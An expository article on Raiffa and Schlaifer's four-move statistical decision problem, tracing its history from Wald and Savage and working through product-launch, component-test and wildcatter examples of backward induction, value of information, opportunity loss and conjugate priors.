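# The canonical statistical decision problem of Raiffa and Schlaifer

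## The four steps of the problem and where it came from

The canonical statistical decision problem models a choice whose payoff depends on an unknown fact, where the person choosing can pay for evidence about that fact before acting. A manager who does not know how many items in a lot of a thousand are defective can inspect some of them before accepting the lot. An engineer who does not know whether a component needs adjusting can use a test that is expensive and sometimes wrong. Both examples come from *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961), the book that gave the model its standard form. Howard Raiffa, a mathematician and statistician, and Robert Schlaifer, a scholar of ancient Greece who had ended up teaching statistics, both worked at the Harvard Business School.

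The word "canonical" is Raiffa's own. Fienberg (2008), in *The Early Statistical Years*, records a conversation in April 2000 in which Raiffa drew the problem on a blackboard as a tree with four moves.

1. The decision maker chooses an experiment, written e. An experiment is any way of gathering evidence, and the choice includes its size. One option is the null experiment, which means acting at once.
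2. Chance settles the sample outcome, z, which is what the experiment shows.
3. The decision maker, having seen z, chooses a terminal act, a. This is the final choice: accept the lot or reject it, adjust the component or leave it alone.
4. Chance reveals the state, θ (the Greek letter theta), which is the unknown fact on which the payoff depends. Statisticians often call it the parameter.

Moves 1 and 3 therefore belong to the decision maker, and moves 2 and 4 to chance. Raiffa and Schlaifer describe the problem as a game against a fictitious player, though chance has no aims and moves according to probabilities that the decision maker has assigned. The tree puts the state last because it follows the order in which the decision maker finds things out. In calendar time the state often comes first. For example, the number of defective items in a lot is usually settled before anybody thinks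 of inspecting it.

### The data of the problem

Before any calculation, the decision maker has to write down six things. Four of them are lists: the terminal acts under consideration, the states that might obtain, the available experiments, and the outcomes those experiments could have. In the lot-inspection example there are two acts (accept or reject), 1,001 states (0 to 1,000 defectives), 1,001 experiments (inspect 0 to 1,000 items), and an outcome for every possible pairing of a sample size with a number of defectives found. Someone has already shortened these lists. Raiffa and Schlaifer held that every analysis begins with a "purely intuitive selection" of the courses of action worth considering, and that formal methods apply only to those selected.

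The fifth item is the utility function, u(e, z, a, θ). It assigns a number to each complete path through the tree, measuring how good it is to run e, see z, choose a and find that the state is θ. The function includes z because an outcome can affect the cost of the experiment as well as provide information. For example, if inspection destroys the items inspected, a sample of i items with j defectives destroys i − j good items, and the firm doesn't know that number until it has the sample results.

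Utility need not equal money. Bell (2016), in *The Legacy of Howard Raiffa*, traces the idea to the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli and a puzzle called the St Petersburg paradox. A fair coin is tossed repeatedly, and the player wins 2ⁿ dollars if the first head comes on toss n. This has probability 1/2ⁿ, so each possible value of n adds one dollar to the average winnings, and since n has no upper limit, the average is infinite. Yet people will pay very little to play. Bernoulli concluded that people behave as if each further increase in the prize matters less to them than the one before. A utility scale can record this. Suppose someone finds 40 dollars for certain as good as an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing. If nothing has utility 0 and 100 dollars has utility 1, then 40 dollars has utility 0.5, although it is less than half the money.

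Once the utilities are set, the decision-maker chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is found by multiplying the utility of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. In 1951 the American statistician Leonard Savage explained decision theory to his colleagues using the question of whether to carry an umbrella, as Giocoli (2011) recounts in *From Wald to Savage*. Suppose carrying the umbrella has utility 8 if it rains and 6 if it stays dry, since an umbrella is a nuisance on a dry day, while leaving it at home has utility 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry. If the probability of rain is 0.3, carrying it has an expected utility of 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 6 = 6.6 and leaving it has 0.7 × 10 = 7, so it is better to leave it at home. If the probability rises to 0.4 and the utilities stay the same, the totals are 6.8 and 6, so it is better to carry it.

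### Probabilities and Bayes' theorem

The sixth item is the probabilities. At move 2 of the tree, the decision maker needs the probability of each outcome, and at move 4, the probability of each state given the outcome just seen. Few people could write these numbers down directly, but they can often supply two other sets of probabilities and calculate the required ones from those.

One member of that pair is the prior probability of each state, meaning the decision maker's probability for it before seeing the sample. In this framework a probability measures a person's confidence, and two sensible people may hold different ones. Bell repeats Frank Ramsey's method for attaching a number to that confidence. A person is offered a choice between a prize if it rains and the same prize if a coin lands heads. If the person is equally willing to take either gamble, he or she is prepared to act as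 though the probability of rain were 0.5, and we might as well say that it is. Raiffa and Schlaifer also assume that the prior does not depend on e. For example, inspecting a lot gives the manager information about its quality but does not change that quality.

The other member is the sampling distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome given each state. It normally comes from a statistical model of the experiment, and even statisticians who reject priors accept it.

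The component test shows how the two combine. The engineer's prior is 0.7 that the component is sound and 0.3 that it needs adjusting. The test gives an encouraging result with probability 0.7 if the component is sound and 0.2 if it needs adjusting. Of a thousand such components, about 700 are sound, and 490 of those give the encouraging result. Of the 300 that need adjusting, 60 give it too. So 550 components in all give the encouraging result, which makes its probability 0.55. Since 490 of those 550 are sound, the encouraging result should raise the engineer's probability that the component is sound from 0.7 to 0.89. The other 450 components give the discouraging result, and 210 of them are sound, so that result should lower the probability to 0.47.

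The figures 0.89 and 0.47 are posterior probabilities, the probabilities of a state after the outcome. The general rule behind them is Bayes' theorem, after Thomas Bayes, who died in 1761:

P(θ | z) = P(θ) × P(z | θ) / P(z)

Here P(θ) is the prior, P(z | θ) is the probability of the outcome given the state, and P(z) is the overall probability of the outcome, which is the sum of P(θ) × P(z | θ) over all the states. In the example, the numerator is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and the denominator, P(z), is 0.49 + 0.06 = 0.55. P(z) goes into the tree at move 2, and P(θ | z) goes in at move 4.

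The likelihood is the sampling probability of the outcome actually seen, read as a function of the state. For the engineer's encouraging result, it is 0.7 if the component is sound and 0.2 if not. These figures are not probabilities of the states, and they do not add up to 1. Bayes' theorem uses only their ratio. The result is 3.5 times as probable if the component is sound, so the odds on soundness rise by that factor, from 7:3 to 49:6.

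Raiffa and Schlaifer list three ways a decision maker can arrive at a full set of probabilities. One is to assess every combination of state and outcome directly, perhaps from a long record kept under constant conditions. Another, which they thought was more common, is to start from the prior and sampling distributions. The third is to assess directly how often each outcome occurs and how likely each state is given each outcome, which fills in the tree without Bayes' theorem. For this reason they thought it misleading to call their approach "Bayesian" and said they used the word only for want of a better one, but the name stuck.

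### A product launch

A small business problem, simple enough to work by hand, has all these ingredients. A firm may launch a product or not. If it launches, it earns 100 when demand turns out to be strong and loses 50 when demand turns out to be weak. If it does not launch, it earns 0. The firm's prior probability for strong demand is 0.4. Before deciding it may run a market test, which costs 5 and comes out either favourable or unfavourable. The test is fallible in both directions:

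| | Demand strong | Demand weak |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Probability of a favourable test | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Probability of an unfavourable test | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The amounts are utilities. They can also stand for money, in thousands of dollars say, provided the firm is large enough to care equally about each thousand. Since the test costs 5 whatever it shows, the outcome z drops out of the utility function, and four rows cover every case:

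| Experiment and act | Demand strong | Demand weak |
|---|---|---|
| No test, launch | 100 | −50 |
| No test, do not launch | 0 | 0 |
| Test, launch | 95 | −55 |
| Test, do not launch | −5 | −5 |

The tree has two experiments (the test and the null experiment), two terminal acts and two states. The null experiment has a single dummy outcome, which is certain and gives the firm no information. There are four complete paths without the test and eight with it. The firm has to decide whether to buy the test and, if it does, what to do after each result.

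### Wald, Savage, Schlaifer and Raiffa

Most statisticians in the 1930s saw their job as saying what could be concluded from data, not as choosing acts. Abraham Wald, a mathematician at Columbia University, began to change this with a 1939 paper on what a statistician stands to lose by each possible mistake. The cost of evidence became a pressing concern during the war. Giocoli tells how Captain Garret Schuyler of the US Navy complained in 1943 that trials of naval shells ran to thousands of rounds, when a seasoned ordnance officer could often see much earlier which method of firing was better. In response, Wald developed a procedure in which the experimenter decides after every observation whether to stop or take another. By 1950, in *Statistical Decision Functions*, he had a general theory that included acts, states, losses and costly experiments, which is everything in the four-move problem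 except the decision maker's own probabilities. Wald did use prior distributions, but as a mathematical device for finding good decision rules, and he said he was not assuming that such priors exist.

Savage, who had worked in the same wartime research group at Columbia, wanted to supply the proper account he thought was missing of what it means to act rationally under uncertainty. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1954) starts from postulates about preferences among acts. One requires a person's preferences to form a consistent ranking, which rules out preferring f to g, g to h and h to f. Another grows out of what he called the sure-thing principle. For example, a businessman is thinking of buying a property and believes that the next presidential election matters to its value. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and that he would also buy if he knew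 the Democrat would win. So he should buy now, without knowing who will win.

The formal version of the principle is stronger. If two acts have different results only when some event occurs, the preference between them must not depend on the results they share when it does not occur. In the product launch, if two plans differ only in what the firm does after a favourable test, the firm should choose between them by considering only that case. Savage derived from postulates of this kind that a consistent person acts as if they assign probabilities to states and utilities to consequences, and maximises expected utility. He offered the postulates as a standard to hold oneself to, something like logic, and admitted that people often fall short of it. Raiffa and Schlaifer took this justification as given and said in their preface that their own task was to supply the techniques and numerical results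 needed to put it to use.

Raiffa had reached the same view differently. Raiffa (2002), in *Decision Analysis*, recalls being hired at Columbia after Wald's death because he was supposed to know Wald's work, and then having to guide doctoral students who knew it better than he did. He also taught the standard courses on hypothesis tests and confidence intervals, and gradually stopped believing in them. He changed his mind because of a 1954 paper by the statistician Herman Chernoff, which used the sure-thing principle and credited it to Herman Rubin. Raiffa reasoned that if the principle holds, a person who has seen a result should not have to consider what he would have done about results that never occurred, yet much of what he was teaching required this. He compared the change to a religious conversion. He read Savage's book afterwards, and it reassured him that he was on the right track.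 His colleagues wanted no personal judgement in what they regarded as a science, so he kept his views to himself for some years.

Raiffa told Fienberg that his Columbia colleagues cared mainly about inferring parameters from observations. He kept returning instead to the problem of how much of a product to stock when demand is unknown. He treated demand as the state and gave it a probability distribution, and the purpose of sampling was to improve that distribution before placing the order.

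Schlaifer knew none of this literature. He had trained as a classical scholar and historian, and the Business School had moved him from subject to subject until its only statistician retired and he took over the course. According to Raiffa, he had never taken a statistics course and had studied no mathematics beyond one semester of calculus. He read Ronald Fisher, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, the founders of the methods then in general use, and concluded that they had nothing to say about a businessman's main difficulty, deciding what to do under uncertainty. So he worked out his own theory, based on the probability judgements of experienced managers, and published it in 1959 as *Probability and Statistics for Business Decisions*. In a 1971 preface to the second edition of his own book, Savage confirmed that these ideas had developed "wholly independently" of his, and called them "more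 down to earth". Giocoli describes both Schlaifer and Raiffa as working independently of Wald and Savage. That can hardly be right about Raiffa, who had lectured on Wald for years, and the preface to the 1961 book lists Wald and Savage among its chief debts.

The two men met when Raiffa moved to Harvard in 1957. In the mornings Raiffa taught Schlaifer some linear algebra, and in the afternoons Schlaifer showed him how to use it. In *Games and Decisions*, written with the psychologist Duncan Luce and published in 1957, Raiffa had drawn game trees whose chance moves carried agreed, objective probabilities. Business students with little mathematics could not follow an analysis without a picture, so during these years at Harvard he adapted the game tree to a single decision maker and took the probabilities from that person's own judgements. He told Fienberg that he had never needed such a tree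 at Columbia because a statistician who refuses to assign a prior has no probabilities to write at moves 2 and 4, and so gains nothing by drawing them.

The 1961 book grew out of a plan for a short research report. Even statisticians who accepted the subjectivist philosophy doubted that anyone could use it, because they thought the calculations looked too complicated and experts would refuse to state their judgements as numbers. Raiffa says that he and Schlaifer set out to show that subjectivists could do whatever the objectivists could do, "only better". Most of the book is therefore a compendium of formulas for working statisticians, and the four-move problem takes up only the opening pages. Raiffa guessed that the original edition sold perhaps three hundred copies, but he must have been thinking of its first years, because the Business School was on its fifth printing by October 1970.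 By then, he and Schlaifer had moved on to problems that they could not fit into four moves.

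## Solving the problem backwards: Raiffa and Schlaifer's position

For problems that fit into four moves, Raiffa and Schlaifer had a complete method. It starts from the decision maker's utilities and probabilities and finds the course of action that agrees with them. They called it hopeless to look for the best of all possible courses, but claimed that someone who has to choose anyway should write down their preferences and probabilities as numbers and calculate what follows.

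They argued for this from premises they thought their opponents shared. In the theory of Neyman and Pearson, a statistician compares rules for acting on data by how often each rule leads to the wrong act in each state. Usually no rule is best in every state. A strict inspection rule, for example, stops more bad lots than a lenient one but also rejects more good lots. To choose between them, the statistician has to consider how much harm each mistake does and how much weight each state deserves. Raiffa and Schlaifer thought both schools accepted this, and that the only real novelty in their own approach was a formal way of doing the weighing, in place of "unaided intuition".

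Raiffa and Schlaifer also doubted that people relied much on intuition. They complained that in most statistical practice people mentioned consequences but did not weigh them. Instead, people based the decision on one of two figures, .05 or .95, which they regarded with the "superstitious awe" that others keep for the number 13. The customary cut-off for calling a result significant is .05 and the customary level of confidence is .95, and neither depends on the consequences of a mistake.

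Raiffa and Schlaifer's boldest claim was that numerical utilities and weights make decisions more objective. A responsible manager's opinion of a supplier usually rests on a good deal of evidence, such as hundreds of earlier lots. Once the manager states that opinion as a probability, the evidence has a definite effect on the decision. This argument is convincing when the manager has such experience. Otherwise the probability is a hunch, and the calculation guarantees only that the decision agrees with it. Some critics thought it wrong to build a logical structure on such imperfect material. Raiffa recalls Savage's answer that it is better to build "on shifting sands than on a void".

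### Working from the end of the tree

Raiffa and Schlaifer start at the far end of the tree and work back to move 1, the choice of experiment, because nobody can judge an experiment without knowing what they would do with its results. They call this backwards induction, or "averaging out and folding back". It has four steps.

1. Take one experiment e, one outcome z and one act a. Only the state is still unknown, so average the utility over the states, using the posterior probabilities: u*(e, z, a) = sum over θ of P(θ | z) × u(e, z, a, θ).
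2. The decision maker controls the act, so being at the point where e has produced z is worth as much as the best act available there: u*(e, z) = maximum over a of u*(e, z, a).
3. Before the experiment the outcome is unknown, so average over the outcomes, using the probability of each: u*(e) = sum over z of P(z | e) × u*(e, z).
4. The decision maker controls the experiment too, so choose the one with the highest value: u* = maximum over e of u*(e).

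The asterisk marks a value that accounts for everything later in the tree. The calculation averages at each chance move and takes the maximum at each of the decision maker's moves. If the state or the outcome is continuous, integrals replace the sums.

The maximum over acts comes inside the average over the experiment's outcomes, so the decision maker can choose a different act for each outcome. Someone who had to choose one act for all outcomes would pay for the experiment and gain nothing from it.

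### The product launch

The firm in the product-launch example needs the probability of each combination of demand and test result. Multiplying the prior by the sampling probabilities gives the following table. For example, the top left entry is 0.4 × 0.8.

| | Demand strong | Demand weak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test favourable | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Test unfavourable | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
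| Total | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

These are joint probabilities, and the right-hand column gives the probability of each test result. Dividing a row by its total gives the posterior probabilities. The probability of strong demand is 0.32 / 0.50 = 0.64 after a favourable test and 0.08 / 0.50 = 0.16 after an unfavourable one.

The firm can now fold back the tree, subtracting the cost of the test at the end. After a favourable test, launching is worth 0.64 × 100 − 0.36 × 50 = 46. Not launching is worth 0, so the firm should launch. After an unfavourable test, launching is worth 0.16 × 100 − 0.84 × 50 = −26, so it should not. Each result has probability 0.5, so the plan is worth 0.5 × 46 + 0.5 × 0 = 23 before costs and 18 after paying 5 for the test.

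Launching without the test is worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 50 = 10, and staying out is worth 0. The testing branch is worth 18, so the firm should buy the test and launch only if the result is favourable. If it had to launch whatever the result, the testing branch would be worth 0.5 × 46 + 0.5 × (−26) − 5 = 5, which is the 10 from launching without the test minus the 5 the test costs.

### A test that would settle the decision but is not worth running

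The engineer's component test, the first problem Raiffa and Schlaifer solve in their book, has the opposite result. The highest utility, 100, is for leaving a sound component alone without testing it. Without a test, leaving alone a component that needs adjusting has a utility of 36, and adjusting has a utility of 82 whatever the component's condition. The cost of the test lowers all of these utilities. After an encouraging test result, leaving the component alone has a utility of 94 if it is sound and 7 if it needs adjusting.

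The encouraging result has probability 0.55 and makes the probability of a sound component 0.891. Leaving the component alone is then worth 0.891 × 94 + 0.109 × 7 = 85, and adjusting it is worth 68. After the discouraging result, adjusting it is worth 65 and leaving it alone is worth a little over 40. So an engineer who runs the test should follow its result, and running the test is worth 0.55 × 85 + 0.45 × 65 = 76. Without the test, leaving the component alone is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 36 = 81 and adjusting it is worth 82. The engineer should therefore adjust it at once, even though an engineer who ran the test would act on its result. The test's expense makes it not worth running, since the same plan would be worth 88 if the test were free.

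In the launch example, the cost of the test is a flat 5 subtracted at the end, but in the engineer's problem the reduction in utility depends on the outcome. Paying for the test lowers the utility of leaving a sound component alone by 6 (from 100 to 94) and that of leaving a faulty one alone by 29 (from 36 to 7). Someone who minds an expense more when things have already gone badly would have utilities like these. The backward calculation can handle them because it assigns a utility to each complete path, so the decision maker never has to state the cost of the experiment separately.

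### Terminal analysis

Working backwards, Raiffa and Schlaifer separate terminal analysis, which is choosing an act after the experiment's outcome is known, from preposterior analysis, which is valuing an experiment before it is run. Only preposterior analysis has to consider the different outcomes the experiment might have.

Suppose the firm has already run its test and the result was favourable. It only needs to compare the expected payoff from launching, 46, with the payoff from not launching, 0. Its choice doesn't depend on what it would have done after an unfavourable result, or on the price of the test, which it has already paid. It doesn't even need the probability of the favourable result. It can multiply the joint probabilities by the payoffs without converting them to posteriors, which gives 0.32 × 100 − 0.18 × 50 = 23. Dividing by 0.5, the probability of the result, turns 23 into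 46, but both figures are positive, so the firm should launch in either case.

Comparing whole decision rules takes more work than solving the problem backwards, because it requires choosing an act for every possible result before knowing what to do about the one that occurred. Raiffa and Schlaifer proved that the two procedures always lead to the same choice, and they preferred working backwards because it avoids the unnecessary work. Raiffa also favored it because the sure-thing principle had persuaded him that results nobody saw should not affect the decision. Many statisticians reject that conclusion, especially when the results could have influenced when the experiment stopped.

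The term terminal analysis is still in use. *Bayesian Optimal Sample Design for Surveys with Heteroscedasticity* (2026), a paper on dividing a survey sample among groups whose members vary by different amounts, uses it for the step of finding the estimate with the smallest expected loss for a fixed sample. The paper then compares sample designs by the losses that remain after that step.

### Filling in the joint probabilities, and the word "Bayesian"

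The backward calculation needs the joint probability of each state and outcome for every experiment, and it works the same way however the decision maker arrived at those probabilities. The launch firm multiplied a prior by sampling probabilities. Another firm might have records of past products showing that half of all tests were favourable, and that 64 per cent of products with a favourable test sold strongly, compared with 16 per cent of the others. It could put these figures straight into the tree. It could also calculate the prior probability of strong sales, which is 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.4.

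Raiffa and Schlaifer's example of this is an oil wildcatter, an independent prospector who must either drill a site or sell the rights to it. Before deciding, he can pay for seismic readings, which use vibrations sent through the ground to show whether the rock below has a closed structure, an open structure or none. Geologists have long records of how often each kind of structure turns out to contain oil, and they can judge how likely each kind is at a given site. They would find it much harder to say how often a site with oil has an open structure. The posterior probabilities therefore come directly from experience, and Raiffa and Schlaifer calculate the prior probability of oil, 0.2, from them as a by-product. The best plan, which they find without using Bayes' theorem, is to pay for the readings and drill unless they show no structure. It has an expected utility of 15.25, compared with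 0 for the best act without readings.

To judge the rule "drill only if the structure is closed", a Neyman–Pearson statistician has to know how often it would lead to drilling when there is no oil. This is the probability of an outcome given a state. The wildcatter's records give probabilities of states given outcomes, so the statistician would have to use Bayes' theorem to calculate the one needed.

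Raiffa and Schlaifer also credit Arthur Schleifer Jr. (not the same person as Schlaifer) with a way of finding the prior from the overall distribution of outcomes. In his case, the state and the outcome together follow a Normal (bell-shaped) distribution and are not independent. The launch example allows a simpler version. Suppose the firm knows that half of all tests are favourable, and that a test is favourable with probability 0.8 when demand is strong and 0.3 when it is weak. If p is the prior probability of strong demand, then 0.8p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.5, so p must be 0.4. In such cases the prior can be calculated without asking anyone for it, although the calculation can fail when there are more states than outcomes.

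The wildcatter's problem shows why Raiffa and Schlaifer objected to the word "Bayesian". Bayes' theorem only converts one set of probabilities into another, so whether anyone needs it depends on which set they have. This is logically right, but it fits their own book less well, because after the first chapter they nearly always start from a prior and a sampling distribution. They considered this the most useful route, and much of the book consists of formulas for deriving the posterior from these two distributions.

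The word "Bayesian" was also fairly new. Fienberg (2006), in *When Did Bayesian Inference Become “Bayesian”?*, traces its first known appearances in print to Fisher, who used it in 1950 to distinguish the older kind of probability from his own. It does not appear in Savage's 1954 book. Schlaifer used it approvingly in his 1959 textbook, and Fienberg points out that it appears throughout the 1961 book, from the preface onwards, despite Raiffa and Schlaifer's objection to it.

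Raiffa still disliked the label "Bayesian" forty years later. He told Fienberg that he would rather be called a subjectivist, because many decisions under uncertainty call for personal probabilities without using Bayes' formula. He and Schlaifer privately described some of their allies as "echt" (genuine), meaning those who went out and got judgements from real people instead of treating the subject as entirely abstract.

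### The notation

The symbols in the 1961 book are another obstacle for readers. Raiffa and Schlaifer apologised for them, saying they should have supplied a magnifying glass with each copy. The system has few elements. A tilde (~) over a letter means that the quantity is still unknown and has a probability distribution. One prime (′) means before the sample, two primes (″) mean after it, and a bar means an average.

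In the launch example, let p be the probability of strong demand. Then p′ is 0.4, and p″ is 0.64 or 0.16, depending on the test result. The firm does not know which until it runs the test, so p″ is itself uncertain and needs a tilde as well. The two values are equally likely, and their average must equal the prior, 0.4, because a firm that expected the test to raise the probability on average should already have raised it. Preposterior analysis consists largely of working with quantities like p″, whose distribution Schlaifer called the pre-posterior distribution.

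Savage reviewed the manuscript favourably but disliked the notation, which he called dazzlingly intricate. Raiffa defended it, saying that when he came back to the subject after years away and had forgotten the theory, the symbols helped him reconstruct it.

### What the backward calculation takes for granted

Critics often objected that nobody could assign a utility to a path through the decision tree, because its costs and profits would be uncertain even if the state were known. Raiffa and Schlaifer replied that this only meant the state had been described incompletely. If the loss from a failed launch might be either 30 or 70, the state can include the size of the loss as well as the strength of demand. This is often unnecessary, because when the uncertain amount is unrelated to the rest of the problem and utility is proportional to it, the decision maker can use its average. Even odds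 on 30 and 70 then give the same answer as a certain loss of 50. The tree could always be extended to cover what happens to the firm after the launch, so at some point the decision maker has to stop and judge directly what the later consequences are worth.

The same goes for branches that nobody has analysed yet. Suppose the firm knows that its test plan is worth 18 and is considering whether to analyse a consumer survey too. It thinks a full analysis has a 0.2 probability of showing that the survey is worth 24, and would otherwise give a figure of 18 or less. The analysis therefore has a 0.2 probability of producing a gain of 6, so its expected value is 1.2. If it would cost more than that in time and trouble, the firm should not bother. Raiffa and Schlaifer recognised that calculating this for every possible analysis would lead to an endless regress, and they expected people to judge it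 informally.

The calculation also assumes that the person who values the experiment will choose the act. Iqbal and Rainforth (2026), in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, drop that assumption from a problem otherwise much like Raiffa and Schlaifer's, with losses to minimise instead of utilities to maximise. Their examples include a drug company whose trial results go to a regulator that applies its own fixed test. Suppose the launch firm's research department runs the market test, but head office launches only when the probability of strong demand is above 0.7. Even a favourable result gives only 0.64, so head office will never launch, and the testing plan is worth −5 to the department instead of 18. The difference, 23, is what Iqbal and Rainforth call the incompatibility cost, the expected loss from having someone else's rule pick the act. The backward method still works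 if the department replaces the maximum at move 3 with the expected utility of whatever act head office will choose.

Folding back rests on a deeper assumption, that each part of the tree has a value of its own. The decision maker replaces everything beyond a given point with a single number, calculated from that part alone. A manager who feels a loss more keenly because a safe profit was available on another branch cannot do this, since the number would then depend on branches the manager did not take. Sarin and Wakker (1994), in *Folding Back in Decision Tree Analysis*, proved that anyone who folds back, and who is indifferent to the order of two successive chance moves, must also accept independence. This condition, which is closely related to the sure-thing principle, says that mixing the same third option into two others should not change the preference between them. Raiffa and Schlaifer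 had openly assumed a version of it, under the nickname "pigs is pigs". The method therefore cannot persuade someone who rejects independence, because that person has no reason to accept its first step.

The method can also take a lot of work. The launch firm had two results to consider, but an experiment with many measurements can have more possible outcomes than anyone could list, each with its own posterior and its own best act. Rossa, Phillips and Rainforth (2026), in *ACTION-BED*, derive the best experiment as Raiffa and Schlaifer did, by working backwards from the final act, but they found the resulting calculation too hard to carry out directly. They therefore train two neural networks together on simulated data, rather than finding the best act separately for each outcome. One network chooses the experiments and the other turns any set of results into an act. The best pair of networks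 gives the same answer as the backward calculation, without anyone having to work out a posterior. The second network is a decision rule in the classical sense, since it assigns an act to every possible outcome, including those that will never occur.

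## What an experiment is worth before it is run

Working backwards through the launch firm's tree gives a value of 18 for buying the market test and 10 for launching at once. The test costs 5, so the testing plan is worth 23 before costs, which is 13 more than launching at once. This 13 is the expected value of sample information (EVSI), the expected gain, before costs, from seeing an experiment's outcome before acting. Subtracting the cost of the test leaves 8, which Raiffa and Schlaifer call the expected net gain of sampling.

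The 13 comes entirely from the unfavourable result. After a favourable result the firm launches, as it would have done without the test, so it gains nothing. After an unfavourable result, which has probability 0.5, the firm gains 26 by dropping a launch that is now worth −26, so the average gain is 13. If the prior probability of strong demand were 0.8 instead of 0.4, launching would still be worth 30 after an unfavourable result. The firm would then launch whatever the result, and the EVSI would be 0, even though the test would still provide information about demand.

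A perfect test would always reveal the true state, so the firm would launch only when demand was strong. It would then earn 100 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, an average of 40. Launching without a test earns 10 on average, so the expected value of perfect information, or EVPI, is 30. No experiment about demand can be worth more than this, so the firm can refuse a survey priced at 35, however accurate it is.

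### When the cost of evidence can be subtracted

Splitting the 8 into 13 minus 5 is legitimate only if the utility function itself splits in two:

u(e, z, a, θ) = u_t(a, θ) − c(e, z)

The first part is the terminal utility, which depends only on the act and the state, and the second is the cost of sampling, which depends only on the experiment and its outcome. Utility separates this way when every consequence is an amount of money and the decision maker values each dollar equally. It does not separate for the component test, because the test's cost in utility depends on the act and the state. The engineer therefore has no single amount to subtract and must compare whole branches.

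The consequences of an experiment can be measured in units other than money. Raiffa and Schlaifer describe a clinic director who must choose between an old drug and a new one and who measures everything in patients cured. The drawback of trying a doubtful drug on fifty more patients is then the number of cures the director expects to lose among them. If side effects mean he would adopt the new drug only if it cured at least five more patients per hundred than the old one, he can subtract five from its cures per hundred. A scientist measuring a physical constant might be willing to make ten more observations to reduce the squared error of the estimate by one unit, and could then measure both accuracy and effort in observations.

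Marschak (1969), in *Economics of Information Systems*, asked when a person can compare sources of information by expected benefit and expected cost alone. He proved that utility must be a weighted difference of benefit and cost if higher expected benefit and lower expected cost are to make a source better whatever the probabilities of the states. Anyone who chooses a source from a chart of expected benefit against expected cost therefore assumes that utility is additive in the two, perhaps without noticing.

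Marschak also complained that statisticians tended to neglect delay. A firm pays for evidence before it acts but benefits only afterwards, so he discounted the benefit. If the launch firm's test delayed payoffs enough to reduce their value by a tenth, the testing plan would be worth 0.9 × 23 − 5 = 15.7, and the net gain would fall from 8 to 5.7. A reduction of about 35 per cent would eliminate the gain.

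### Opportunity loss

The opportunity loss of an act, also called regret, is how much less it pays than the best act in the true state. If demand is weak, the firm's best payoff is 0, from not launching, so a launch that loses 50 has an opportunity loss of 50. If demand is strong, not launching has an opportunity loss of 100, even though the firm loses no money.

| Act | Loss if demand strong | Loss if demand weak | Expected loss | Expected payoff |
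|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 0 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Do not launch | 100 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

In each row the last two figures add up to 40, the average payoff of a firm that always knows the state. This average depends on the prior but not on the act. The expected payoff of any act is therefore 40 minus its expected loss, so the act with the smallest expected loss has the largest expected payoff. The same holds for experiments. If the firm tests, it may still launch into weak demand after a favourable result, with an expected loss of 0.36 × 50 = 18, or miss strong demand after an unfavourable one, with an expected loss of 0.16 × 100 = 16. The average is 17, and adding the test's cost of 5 gives 22, which is less than the 30 for launching at once. The expected payoff of testing is 40 − 22 = 18, which matches the backward calculation.

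Without evidence, the smallest expected loss is 30. Perfect information would remove all of that loss, so the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is 30. The test reduces the expected loss to 17, so its expected value of sample information (EVSI) is 13.

One reason to use opportunity losses, which give the same answer as payoffs, is that people can sometimes state losses when they cannot state payoffs. A shop deciding how much of a product to stock may find it very hard to work out the net profit on an order, because that requires allocating a share of the costs of purchasing, receiving and bookkeeping. If those costs do not depend on the size of the order, they cancel out of the opportunity loss, and the shop needs to know only the cost of having one unit too many or too few.

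The expected loss that remains after one experiment also limits how much a better experiment could add. The market test leaves an expected loss of 17, so the firm should never pay more than 17 extra for a larger study. When the experiments are samples of different sizes, Raiffa and Schlaifer suggest starting with the limit set by the EVPI and then calculating the expected loss that a small sample would leave. That loss is often much less than the EVPI, so this one calculation can rule out most of the larger sizes.

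### Conjugate priors

The firm had to work out only two posterior distributions, one for each test result. If a factory wants to know what fraction of its output is defective, the state can be any number between 0 and 1, and a sample of a thousand items has 1,001 possible outcomes even if only the number of defectives counts. Preposterior analysis needs a posterior for each outcome. Raiffa and Schlaifer made this manageable by choosing priors that Bayes' theorem changes in a simple way.

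Their method works when a fixed number of figures can summarise a sample of any size. Suppose each item is defective with probability p, independently of the others. A particular sequence with r defectives in n items has probability pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ, so the posterior depends on the sample only through r and n, however large the sample is. Together, r and n are a sufficient statistic, a summary that leads to the same posterior as the full data. Some processes have no sufficient statistic of fixed size. If each observation comes from one of two bell-shaped distributions with unknown centres, and nobody knows which, the analyst has to keep every observation.

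For the defectives, Raiffa and Schlaifer take a prior with the same algebraic form as the likelihood, called a beta distribution. Its height at p is proportional to

p^(r′−1) × (1 − p)^(n′−r′−1)

where the decision maker chooses r′ and n′ to fit his or her opinion. The mean of the distribution is r′/n′. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood adds the exponents, so the posterior is another beta distribution with r″ = r′ + r and n″ = n′ + n. A prior whose family survives updating in this way is a conjugate prior. It works because two samples from the same process can always be pooled into one, with the same kind of summary. A prior that looks like the likelihood of an earlier sample combines with the new data as that earlier sample would have done.

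Suppose the clinic director at first considers every cure rate for the new drug equally likely, which is the beta distribution with r′ = 1 and n′ = 2. He tries the drug on 49 patients and it cures 22. Now r′ = 23 and n′ = 51, so his mean for the cure rate is 0.451. He knows that the old drug cures half of all patients. He must decide whether to abandon the new drug or try it on 50 more patients first.

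Raiffa and Schlaifer calculate that the further trial is worth 0.0206 cures for each later patient whom the decision affects. This figure must be wrong, because no trial can be worth more than the EVPI, which is only about 0.01 cures per patient. They appear to have swapped two figures when substituting into their formula. The correct substitution gives about 0.004. The trial results in about 2.5 fewer cures among the 50 patients, so it is worthwhile only if the decision will affect more than about 600 later patients. With the printed figure, the threshold would be about 120.

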